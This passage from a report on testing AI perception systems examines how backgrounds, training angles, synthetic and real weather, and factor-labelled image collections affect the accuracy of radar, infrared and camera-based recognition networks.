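| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, the background-only network received only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image, yet it identified the vehicle correctly in nearly three out of four images. On ATRNet-STAR, it reached 63.3 percent, about 25 times chance. The position of the square could have been a clue in ATRNet-STAR because the vehicles are not all centered, so Shaya tested a network that received only the outline of the square. That network scored 5.2 percent.

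The score is high partly because the test used familiar scenes. Liu and colleagues assigned images to training and test at random, and cost and time kept them from moving the vehicles often. A test image can therefore show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground as a training image, taken from a slightly different direction. The infrared data had the same flaw, because training and test frames came from the same videos.

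A background-only score measures how much information the background contains, but a network that receives the full image may use less of it. Testing the network in new scenes is a better way to measure that use. Shaya trained networks on sandstone and bare soil and tested them in the city, the factory and the woodland. With full images, accuracy was 96.8 percent on other images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8 percent, with gains in all three. The networks had therefore relied on the training backgrounds enough that unfamiliar backgrounds lowered their accuracy.

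Most of the loss remains without the background, however, since the vehicle-only network still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. Ground inside the square may account for part of that. The square is 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle box is 45, so the vehicle fills less than a third of a typical "vehicle only" picture. The vehicle's own appearance changes too. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees put vehicles in radar shadow, and how echoes from nearby trees can overlap the vehicles in the image because radar sorts echoes by distance. Shaya's controls can't separate these causes.

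Six detectors that Liu and colleagues tested did no better. Their mean average precision fell from 84–96 percent in familiar scenes to 20–37 percent after the same change of scene. But the best of the six still scored 88 percent when trained on one radar band and tested on another.

These results give some support to a terrain factor. A plan with two levels, "open" and "cluttered", would have exposed the drop, and Shaya's accuracy with full images was similar in the three cluttered scenes, at 20 to 24 percent. Testers would have learned that the network fails among buildings and trees, but not whether the ground, the shadows or the overlapping echoes caused the failure. They would need to know the cause to predict the result in another town.

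Training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that developers train on a large general collection before adapting it to a task. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts, whereas ConvNeXt first learned from photographs. With full images, the two networks scored within half a point of each other on both datasets. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt, and it led in every training run. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about ground texture, but has not tested this.

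In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent, 6 points below ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 percent for a ConvNeXt, so the ranking probably depends on training details. Shaya tested only one foundation model and had to enlarge the images to the model's input size.

### Distance from the training angles

Depression angle is an ideal factor for a test plan because the crew can set it and the aircraft records it for every image. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some of the four angles and tested them at the others. Every network received 230 images of each vehicle, regardless of how many angles they came from. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks trained at a single angle.

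| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

At a test angle of 45 degrees, accuracy was 71 percent for the network trained at 30 degrees and 41 percent for the one trained at 15. The difficulty of a 45-degree test angle therefore depends on the training angle, whereas it would be a property of the angle itself for a radar whose errors come from noise. Over all 14 combinations of training angles, mean accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

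A factor such as depression angle can thus matter mainly through its distance from the training data. A response surface fitted to depression angle would describe one trained network, and retraining that network on other angles could reverse the slope. The same may be true of range, since the infrared detectors failed just beyond their training distances. The Department of Defense's manual calls for testers to explain the relation between training and test data, and the gap between training and test angles would measure part of it. Testers need the developer's records of the training data to calculate that gap.

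The gap explains much of the variation in accuracy, but not all of it. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 percent, and every result below 42 percent came from a test angle of 60 degrees. Across Shaya's 28 combinations of training and test angles, the gap alone accounts for about half of the variance in accuracy, and the gap and test angle together account for almost nine-tenths. Fitting ten group averages to 28 results inflates the second figure somewhat, and both figures concern average accuracy rather than single images. Still, the gap and test angle, which a tester can read from records, predict these averages well.

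Training on more angles did not improve accuracy when the amount of data stayed fixed. At a gap of 15 degrees, mean accuracy was 58 percent with one training angle, 58 percent with two and 56 percent with three. Adding images from a distant angle could lower accuracy. Networks tested at 45 degrees scored 71.0 percent after training at 30 degrees, but 63.9 percent after training at both 15 and 30.

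More data might change that, but it made little difference to the largest gap in the results of Liu and colleagues. They trained on all their images from 15 degrees, an average of over 600 per vehicle, and their ConvNeXt scored 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees. Shaya's networks, with 230 images per vehicle, scored 55, 41 and 22 percent at the same angles.

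Liu and colleagues also trained networks on vehicles facing within one 60-degree range of headings and tested them on the other headings. Nine of the ten networks were more accurate on vehicles facing the opposite way than on those turned roughly sideways, although the opposite headings are further away in degrees. This is probably because a vehicle's outline from behind resembles its outline from the front. Degrees are therefore not always the right measure of distance, and a planner who used the difference in heading as a factor would wrongly expect accuracy to fall steadily as the difference grew.

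Missing training angles do more harm when they affect only some vehicles. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicles at both 15 and 60 degrees and on the other ten at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, accuracy on those ten was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had training images at that angle. The networks labeled 89.5 percent of the images as one of the other 30 vehicles. Shaya attributes this to the networks using the look of a 60-degree image as a shortcut, since every such image in training showed one of those 30. The networks were right about 69 percent of the time on the 30 vehicles, so a tester who used only those would not suspect a problem.

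### Useful surroundings and varied training

Using the surroundings is often sensible. At 2 km the tank in the earlier examples is less than 12 pixels high, and a road or a tree line may be better evidence of what it is than those pixels. In familiar scenes, Shaya's network did 0.6 points better on MSTAR with the background than without it, and 3.5 points better on ATRNet-STAR. Some cues outside the vehicle are also dependable because the vehicle causes them. A vehicle still casts a radar shadow when it moves to a new site with different ground, and Heiligers and Huizing got 77 percent accuracy on MSTAR from the shadows alone.

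Even in familiar scenes, the evidence is mixed on whether the background helps. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two older networks on MSTAR images with different amounts of the surroundings masked, and accuracy fell as more background remained. The effect may therefore depend on the network as well as the scene.

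Developers can train a network to depend less on the surroundings. Peng and colleagues kept the original training images, added copies with blank or random ground, and penalized the network when its internal description of a vehicle changed with the ground. Cutting out the vehicle before classifying it is a more obvious approach, but Dong and colleagues warn that this can remove parts of the target, and Peng and colleagues add that a precise outline is hard to get before the system has identified the vehicle.

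With this training, replacing the ground with real clutter lowered each of the six networks' accuracy by less than 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 points before. Accuracy on the original images fell by at most 1.3 points, so the networks had evidently not needed the background to do well on MSTAR. But making the ground 3 decibels brighter still lowered the accuracy of three networks by 17 to 22 points. Also, every altered test image was a composite, like the added training images.

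The gain was much smaller for the everyday photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 extra images of objects on swapped backgrounds, 9 percent of the training set. The retrained detector kept 38.5 percent of its normal average precision on new backgrounds, compared with 34.6 percent without the extra images. Misses on unedited photographs fell by 18 percent, but this benefit may not come from the backgrounds, because adding copies with shrunken objects reduced misses by 21 percent.

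Neither remedy has been tested on a real change of scene like the one from bare soil to a factory. The nearest evidence comes from HDANet, a radar network that learns to outline and classify the vehicle at the same time. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it was the most accurate network in the new scenes, but its accuracy was 33.6 percent there, compared with 89.1 percent in familiar ones.

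## Weather, blur and noise as adjustable image degradations

Weather is on nearly every factor list, but testers can't control when fog occurs, and collections of real bad-weather images are small. Foggy Driving, a set of real road scenes, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Researchers therefore often take clear images in which people have already labeled the objects and apply a formula that adds fog, blur or noise. Such a change is called a corruption, and the setting that controls its strength is called its severity. If this one number predicted how much worse a detector performs in real fog, weather would be easy to include in a short list of factors.

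### Fog as a formula

Fog changes an image in two ways. Its droplets scatter away some of the light from an object before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which adds a gray veil. The standard model, named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$I$ is the brightness the camera records, and $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air. $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance $d$. The thickness of the fog, $\beta$, is the severity setting.

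Suppose a tank has a gray value of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, the soil behind it has a value of 100, the haze has a value of 200, and $\beta$ is 1 per kilometer.

| | Clear air | Haze, 1 km | Haze, 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving light $t$ | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Tank | 50 | 144.8 | 179.7 |
| Soil | 100 | 163.2 | 186.5 |
| Difference | 50 | 18.4 | 6.8 |

Increasing the range from 1 to 2 km removes almost two-thirds of the remaining difference between tank and soil. It also reduces the height of the vehicle in the earlier example from 23 to 11.5 pixels.

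Thickness and distance enter the formula only as the product $\beta d$. Doubling the thickness at 1 km therefore gives the same gray values as moving to 2 km, though the tank covers more pixels at 1 km. A plan that varies both factors has to estimate their interaction. A plan with the levels "clear" and "haze" does not specify $\beta$. At 2 km, the difference between tank and soil is 18.4 gray levels if $\beta$ is 0.5 but only 0.9 if $\beta$ is 2, which a camera may lose when it rounds to whole numbers. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by recording visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 2 percent of its original value. Visibility is about $3.9/\beta$, or 7.8 km for the thinner haze and 2 km for the thicker one.

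The formula needs the distance to the object shown at each pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Simpler fog corruptions add a patchy haze that doesn't thicken with distance.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The best-known set of corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs at five severities each, for 75 altered versions of every picture. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, list them in four groups:

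- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic warping, large pixels and JPEG compression

For each corruption, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, an early network. A score of 100 means the network makes as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50, a common later network, scores 66 on fog and 89 on glass blur.

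Most of these corruptions leave the objects in place, so labeled boxes remain valid. This let Claudio Michaelis and colleagues apply the scheme to detectors in 2019. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes later versions, including one with 27 degradations for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Two others, Flir-C and LLVIP-C, apply similar corruptions to infrared images, which are closer to what a military night sight records.

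### Severity as a test factor

Severity has the properties that DOT&E looks for in a factor. A tester can set it exactly, at almost no cost, and its effect is usually large and orderly. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that, for most corruptions, the average precision of four recent detectors fell steadily as severity rose. The tester can also apply every severity to the same images, so differences in background or target can't explain the drop.

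Adjustable intensity also lets a tester record a more informative response than hit or miss. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes earlier work by Pettersen and Zhu, who raised the intensity of a degradation on each image until detection first failed, then averaged those intensities. The spread of the intensities within a cell would also show the tester how much the cell's images differ in difficulty.

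Severity numbers need careful interpretation, as a benchmark of aerial search-and-rescue images illustrates. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors to find people in clear daylight images and tested them under nine computed conditions at three severities. They used two datasets, SARD, which consists of frames from low-flying drones, and HERIDAL, which consists of large photographs taken from high altitude. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a search crew would have to. The table shows the percentage of people found at the highest severity.

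| Condition | Faster R-CNN, SARD | RT-DETR, SARD | YOLOv11, SARD | YOLOv11, HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 76.9 |
| Rain streaks | 77.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 5.6 |
| Glare from water | 62.9 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 65.3 |
| Motion blur | 39.8 | 32.9 | 47.8 | 0.3 |
| Smoke | 30.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 | 40.7 |
| Firelit haze | 40.7 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Dust | 16.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| Low light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

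The same severity of motion blur had very different effects on the two datasets because Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to the width of the frame. At the highest severity, it smeared each point across 100 pixels in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD, while most people in both datasets had boxes with areas between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels. To apply a blur result to another camera, a tester should therefore express the blur as a fraction of the target's size. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for networks that count people, similarly ties blur length to the typical distance between neighboring heads.

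Images with nearly equal contrast can also differ in difficulty for a detector. Simulated smoke and dust used the same fog formula, and at the highest severity they left the images with almost the same contrast. YOLOv11 found 39.1 percent of the people in SARD through smoke but only 5.8 percent through dust. The dust was brown and grainy and had a different pattern of thin and thick patches, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences affected detection.

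The low-light results show that testing too few levels can mislead. The three severities reduced the light by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves it. YOLOv11's detection rate in SARD fell from 89.1 percent on the clear images to 18.4, 0.7 and 0 percent. A straight line between the clear images and the highest severity would predict about 30 percent at 2.94 stops, where the measured rate was 0.7 percent. The highest severity also can't distinguish the detectors, because all three found nobody. At 1.60 stops, Faster R-CNN found 45.1 percent of the people in HERIDAL, while RT-DETR found none.

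Most of these failures were misses, so an operator could not tell an empty field from one in which the detector had stopped working. The boxes that remained usually stayed on the person. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) also reports that computed weather mainly caused misses rather than false alarms in detectors that look for drones in the sky. Glare from water was an exception in *AegisBench*, raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms in SARD from 33 to 655, which a test of detection probability alone would not reveal.

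### Whether one degradation predicts another

In the table above, YOLOv11 did best of the detectors in smoke and worst in firelit haze, although both corruptions use the fog formula and differ mainly in the color of the haze. In HERIDAL too, YOLOv11 found the most people in smoke and Faster R-CNN found the most in firelit haze. A buyer who tested the detectors only in smoke would therefore choose the wrong one for a fire at night.

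Early work on classifiers found that training on one image corruption usually gave little protection against others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, trained copies of ResNet-50 on selected ImageNet-C corruptions. With some exceptions, the networks improved only on the corruptions they were trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training did carry over between some types of noise. Training ResNet-50 with speckle noise, which is not among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, lowered its error score from 82 to 47 on shot noise and from 83 to 55 on impulse noise. The score barely changed on motion blur, from 78 to 77, and stayed at 66 on fog.

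Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offered an explanation: training helps with corruptions that look similar to the altered images in the training set. They measured how each alteration changes a network's internal description of an image, averaged over many images. If $f(a)$ is that average change for a training alteration $a$, and $\bar f(c)$ the same for a test corruption $c$, the distance between training and test is

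$$d = \min_a \lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \rVert$$

Taking the minimum means that only the closest training alteration counts. A network trained with impulse noise in a very small share of its images still handled that noise well, so rare examples can be enough.

In one study, researchers trained networks on a set of small photographs with 512 combinations of simple alterations, such as shifts and color changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions tested, the distance between the alterations and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the networks' error, but the measure failed for brightness. Shifts, for example, helped against motion blur because the training method overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which produced something like blur.

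To check whether published training methods had benefited from such similarities, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, choosing severities that gave an ordinarily trained network about the same average error on both sets (58.1 percent on ImageNet-C and 57.7 percent on the new set). A method that adds patches of noise to training images lowered the error to 49.3 percent on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6 percent on the new set. AugMix, which blends several kinds of alteration, kept more of its advantage, with errors of 49.2 and 52.4 percent. Some improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, especially after varied training.

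As with the radar angles, a severity curve for fog reflects both the detector and its training history. If the developer trained the detector on the tester's fog formula, the curve may look flat mainly because the detector has learned that formula, rather than because it handles real fog well. Testers can reduce this risk by asking which alterations the developer used in training and including some that look different.

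Training a detector on one condition can also make it worse under others. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained each SARD detector with images at the two milder low-light levels. At the darkest level, which they left out of the training, detection rose from zero to 12.1 percent for Faster R-CNN, 5.9 percent for RT-DETR and 18.8 percent for YOLOv11. In the 24 other degraded conditions, Faster R-CNN gained 3.7 points on average, while YOLOv11 lost 1.9 and RT-DETR lost 4.3.

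Average scores over many corruptions are more consistent than scores on single ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared detectors' mean scores on 15 corruptions that treat the image as flat with their mean scores on ten that use distance information, and found a very strong correlation. The paper suggests that developers can usually skip the second set unless they care about particular effects such as fog or motion blur. The correlation may partly reflect overall quality, since a detector that is more accurate on clear images tends to score higher on both sets. Even with a perfect correlation, scores on the first set could be used to rank detectors but not to find any detector's miss rate in fog.

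### Computed and real degradations

Taori and colleagues removed the effect of overall quality when they asked whether corruptions predict performance on real, unaltered images. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary networks on a new test set against their accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a curve $\beta$ (unrelated to the thickness of fog). A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new set beyond what that curve predicts:

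$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

In a study of 204 networks, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs. The correlation was −0.01 for household objects in varied scenes, and 0.61 and 0.52 for two sets of video frames. The study concluded that average scores on corruptions are at best weak predictors of robustness to natural changes.

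However, none of those natural test sets isolates weather or blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 real blurry photographs and compared nine versions of ResNet-50 on them and on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.95. Differences in overall accuracy can't explain much of this agreement, because eight of the nine versions had error rates within 3 percentage points of each other on sharp photographs.

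The order of the networks carried over from computed blur to real blur better than the size of the gains did. The best training method lowered the average error by 20 percentage points on computed blur, from 65 to 45 percent, but by only 7 on real blur, from 58.7 to 51.7 percent. A tester could use computed blur to choose between these networks, but would greatly overestimate the improvement in the field.

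Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagreed because they used different real images. Computed corruptions can resemble real blur but not a change of place. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a change of place with storefront pictures from Google's street-level photography. A network trained on North American stores got 27.2 percent of new ones wrong. The error rate was 28.6 percent for pictures from an older camera, about 28 percent for pictures from other years, and 56.7 percent for pictures from France. None of the four special training methods brought the French figure below 55 percent. Severity settings describe the camera and the air but not the place, so this is the more worrying result for an official who wants to know how a model would perform in another desert.

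Some kinds of synthetic weather are also better proxies for real weather than others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a road scene, comparing their scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a collection of driving images in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across networks, the correlation was 0.867 between scores on synthetic and real snow, but only 0.270 between scores on the brightness corruption and real night. The low correlation for night is less surprising given that ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter. Synthetic fog was also a poor proxy for real fog, although scores averaged over all conditions correlated strongly.

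Vinaykumar and Kamasani modeled darkness more carefully, with fewer photons and more noise, and then tested YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from drones. It found 2 of 759 people, close to the zero percent it detected at the darkest simulated level. Low-light training raised detection at that level to 18.8 percent, but the retrained model found only 4 people in the real images. The night images show city streets rather than rescue scenes, so the change of place may explain many of the misses. Daytime images of the same cities would have been the right comparison.

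### Driving detectors in real weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. Compared with clear BDD100K images, mean average precision fell by at most 3 percent in fog, 16 to 24 percent in snow, 19 to 35 percent in rain and 50 to 63 percent at night.

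The fog result looks reassuring in large part because the score weights cars, buses, trucks and people equally, even though the fog images contain only 23 buses. The detectors scored higher on those buses than on buses in clear weather, which hid a loss of 9 to 13 percent on people. At night, 57 buses and 22 trucks account for half the score, and the loss on the 2,000 cars was 22 to 34 percent, much smaller than the average loss.

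Weather is also confounded with place and camera, because the clear images come from a different dataset. ACDC includes matching views of its scenes in normal conditions. Testing on labelled versions of those views would show how much of each loss comes from the weather.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated test by NIST in which fog was one of the two most harmful conditions. A virtual car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The researchers varied cloud, precipitation, fog, and the direction and height of the sun at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction in a full factorial design of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ runs. The average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car was within 25.55 m of the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry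 road.

Fog and low sun mattered most. The lowest sun setting was 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" here means night rather than glare. This result agrees with the poor night results of the other two studies. Vassilev and colleagues identified the worst conditions largely by the spread in confidence, which can be misleading because the spread is small when every detector fails. But the average confidence of YOLOv8, their example detector, also fell as the fog thickened, so the fog result doesn't depend on the spread alone.

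The fog formula could explain why the simulated and real results differ. In fog with a visibility of 390 m, $\beta$ is 10 per kilometer. A car 20 m away keeps 82 percent of its contrast, while one 200 m away keeps 14 percent. Two "fog" tests can therefore give very different results if the thickness of the fog or the distance to the objects differs.

In the simulation, confidence depended on occlusion as well as weather. In one run under a clear sky, a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, and confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 m. With the same ambulance at night in heavy rain, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m even though the sign appeared larger. A fitted curve that always rises as range falls could not reproduce that dip.

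### What the label "rain" leaves open

The simulator has a single precipitation setting, which controls falling rain, puddles and water droplets on the camera together, so the test can measure only their joint effect. Hasan and Peng treat rain streaks as one corruption and dirt or water on the lens as another. Vinaykumar and Kamasani model rain as streaks and a dim, blurred veil, without droplets or puddles.

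On a real road these effects have different causes and can occur separately, so two runs with the same rain-gauge reading can differ in all of them. A droplet on the lens blurs the same part of every frame until it is removed. A wet road reflects headlights, which puts bright shapes below the vehicles, and it can stay wet for an hour after the rain has stopped, when a test log might already list the weather as clear. Spray depends on the speed and distance of other traffic and hides the lower part of the vehicle that throws it up. Falling rain reduces contrast more at greater distances, much as fog does.

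This makes rain results hard to compare. In *AegisBench*, the heaviest rain streaks reduced YOLOv11's detection in SARD by only 3.6 points, while the driving detectors lost 19 to 35 percent of their average precision in real rain. The larger loss could come from reflections, droplets or spray, or from the change of location and camera. Hasan and Peng matched their rain to the contrast and color saturation of real rainy photographs, which makes the overall appearance more realistic but doesn't add reflections, droplets or spray.

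Rain can also increase the distance at which the detector must recognize the sign. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. They used the dry distance in all runs, including the rainy ones, so a detector that passed in simulated rain might still recognize the sign too late on a wet road. Even if the test budget allows only two levels of rain, a planner can easily record the state of the road, the lens and the traffic ahead for each run.

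## Image collections built around named factors

Recording the state of the road, the lens and the traffic helps only if those records predict a detector's errors. Researchers can check this with image collections built around named factors. For some collections, they set the factors themselves, by telling a photographer where to put a chair or by placing a computer model of one in front of a virtual camera. For others, they labeled the factors in existing photographs.

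Choosing each factor's level at random, as on a test range, keeps other differences between images from systematically biasing the comparison. Labelling existing photographs doesn't prevent this bias, because rainy photographs may also be dark, blurred and full of umbrellas. Most of these collections test classifiers rather than detectors.

### Photographs taken to instructions

Photographs that people post online usually show a chair upright and in a room where chairs belong. To avoid this bias, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) recruited 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. A box drawn over the phone's camera image showed how to turn the object, and participants matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

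This design has three factors and 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 cells. The collection has about 160 pictures of each of its 313 kinds of household object, so for any one kind most cells are empty and few contain two pictures. Barbu and colleagues could compare kitchens with bedrooms but could hardly measure how much pictures of one kind of object vary within a cell. Randomization was also incomplete. About 48 percent of the 95,824 submitted pictures failed the checks, often because participants had photographed a screen instead of an object. Some objects are harder to turn than others, so rotation still varied with the type of object.

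Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and found accuracy 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. They attribute the drop to the three controls and report that each one lowered accuracy. But random assignment makes comparisons fair only within ObjectNet. The two collections also differ in who took the pictures, which cameras they used and what else is in the frame, so the three factors may not account for the whole drop.

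Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, examined one of these other differences. A picture of a banana on a kitchen counter may also show a toaster, and a network that outputs "toaster" is marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the labeled object in 18,574 pictures and tested the networks on only the area inside the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points over the same software's results on whole pictures, and for bananas it rose from 27 to 70 percent.

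Barbu and colleagues had published higher scores for whole pictures, and the gain over those was only 10 to 15 points, which leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. An earlier version of the analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), estimated that at least 15 points of the gap would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores.

A property missing from ObjectNet's list therefore accounted for at least 10 points, and perhaps as many as 30. Cropping removes neighboring objects, but it also puts more pixels on the target, because the software enlarges the crop to the network's input size. Borji's comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Some of the remaining errors may come from the dataset rather than the networks, since Borji also found mislabeled pictures and objects that people could identify only by reading the packaging.

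### Newer networks on the same pictures

The largest recent networks no longer do worse on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of networks that were trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and classify a picture by matching it to a category name. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Vision parameters | Image width | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared kinds | ObjectNet, all 313 kinds |
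|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 billion | 224 pixels | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| 0.32 billion | 336 pixels | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| 1.88 billion | 448 pixels | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

On the object categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the smallest network scored 6.5 points lower than it did on ImageNet, and the largest scored 2.8 points higher. The comparison is only approximate because ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds that are hard to tell apart. Another recent network, from *DINOv3* (2025), scored 82.3 percent on ImageNet and 80.5 percent on ObjectNet.

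The rooms, viewpoints and rotations in the pictures have not changed since 2019, so how much they hurt performance depends heavily on the network. More varied training images are a likely reason for the improvement. However, the larger networks in the table also use wider images, so extra pixels on the object may explain part of the improvement.

Small networks still score lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and further training can widen the gap. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a small version of CLIP, an earlier network trained on captioned images, scored 64.4 percent on ImageNet and 54.7 percent on ObjectNet. After more training on a smaller set of captioned images, its best ImageNet score was 66.6 percent, but its ObjectNet score had fallen to 51.0 percent, a decline that testing on ImageNet alone would have missed.

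### Sixteen labels for existing photographs

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, added factor labels to the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to score networks on ImageNet. An annotator compared each photograph with three typical ones from the same category and ticked every factor that differed. The list had 16 factors:

- **Position and visibility:** pose, partial view, blocking by an object, blocking by a person, and other prominent objects
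- **Size and light:** smaller, larger, brighter and darker
- **Appearance:** color, pattern, texture, shape, background, picture style and subcategory, such as a minivan among cars

Annotators ticked pose for 80 percent of the photographs and background for 71 percent, but texture for less than 2 percent. A label that applies to most images can't do much to distinguish the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore used the annotators' written comments to pick one main factor for each photograph. Pose or background was the main factor for nearly 30,000 photographs.

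They then compared the error rate for each main factor with the overall rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{factor})}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A vision transformer with 84 percent overall accuracy had an error rate 2.02 to 2.11 times its average on photographs whose main difference was texture, occlusion or subcategory, so it got about a third of them wrong. Networks generally did better than their own average when the main difference was pose or background.

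Texture, blocking by an object and subcategory have the highest ratios, but they were the main factor in only 949 photographs, which account for about 4 percent of the transformer's errors. Whether a photograph belongs to this group explains about 0.5 percent of the variance in hits and misses. The share would be higher in a collection where half the objects were partly hidden, such as one of tanks under netting.

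ImageNet-X also provides evidence for short lists. Among 209 networks, those with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor, so the same factors were hard for most networks. Annotators summed up each difference in one word, and the 20 most common words all fit into the 16 factors. The list therefore covers what people notice, though a network may also respond to details people overlook.

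The factor labels are hard to interpret as causes. The "typical" photographs were the ones that an ordinary network, ResNet-50, had classified most confidently, so a ticked factor partly means that a photograph differs from those that networks classify easily. Factors also vary with category. Photographs of dogs, for example, differ more in pose and less in color than other photographs do. Finally, ImageNet's labels were least accurate for the factors on which the best networks did worst, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers to mislabeled photographs.

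Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained copies of ResNet-50 with different amounts of random color change. Stronger color changes made the network less sensitive to color and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Low-light training had a similar side effect on two of the detectors in *AegisBench*.

### Nine factors in a renderer

A renderer gives researchers control over every property of a scene. PUG:ImageNet, a 2023 collection, used a game engine to vary the background, size, texture, orientation and lighting of 724 objects. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, assembled 2,618 realistic object models from 560 ImageNet categories, together with software that renders them on demand. A user can set nine factors to any value within their ranges:

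- **Camera:** distance, elevation, direction around the object and roll
- **Light:** direction, elevation and power
- **Background:** the hue and saturation of a plain color

To measure the effects, Galella and colleagues took objects from 100 categories and rendered 5,000 images of each object. They chose the factor values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations. A grid with only four levels per factor would have needed $4^9$ = 262,144 images per object. They then ran 20 networks on the rendered images.

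The response was a margin, which is a continuous measure like those DOT&E recommends. If $z_c$ is the network's raw score for the correct category and $z_i$ its score for category $i$, the margin is

$$m = z_c - \max_{i \neq c} z_i$$

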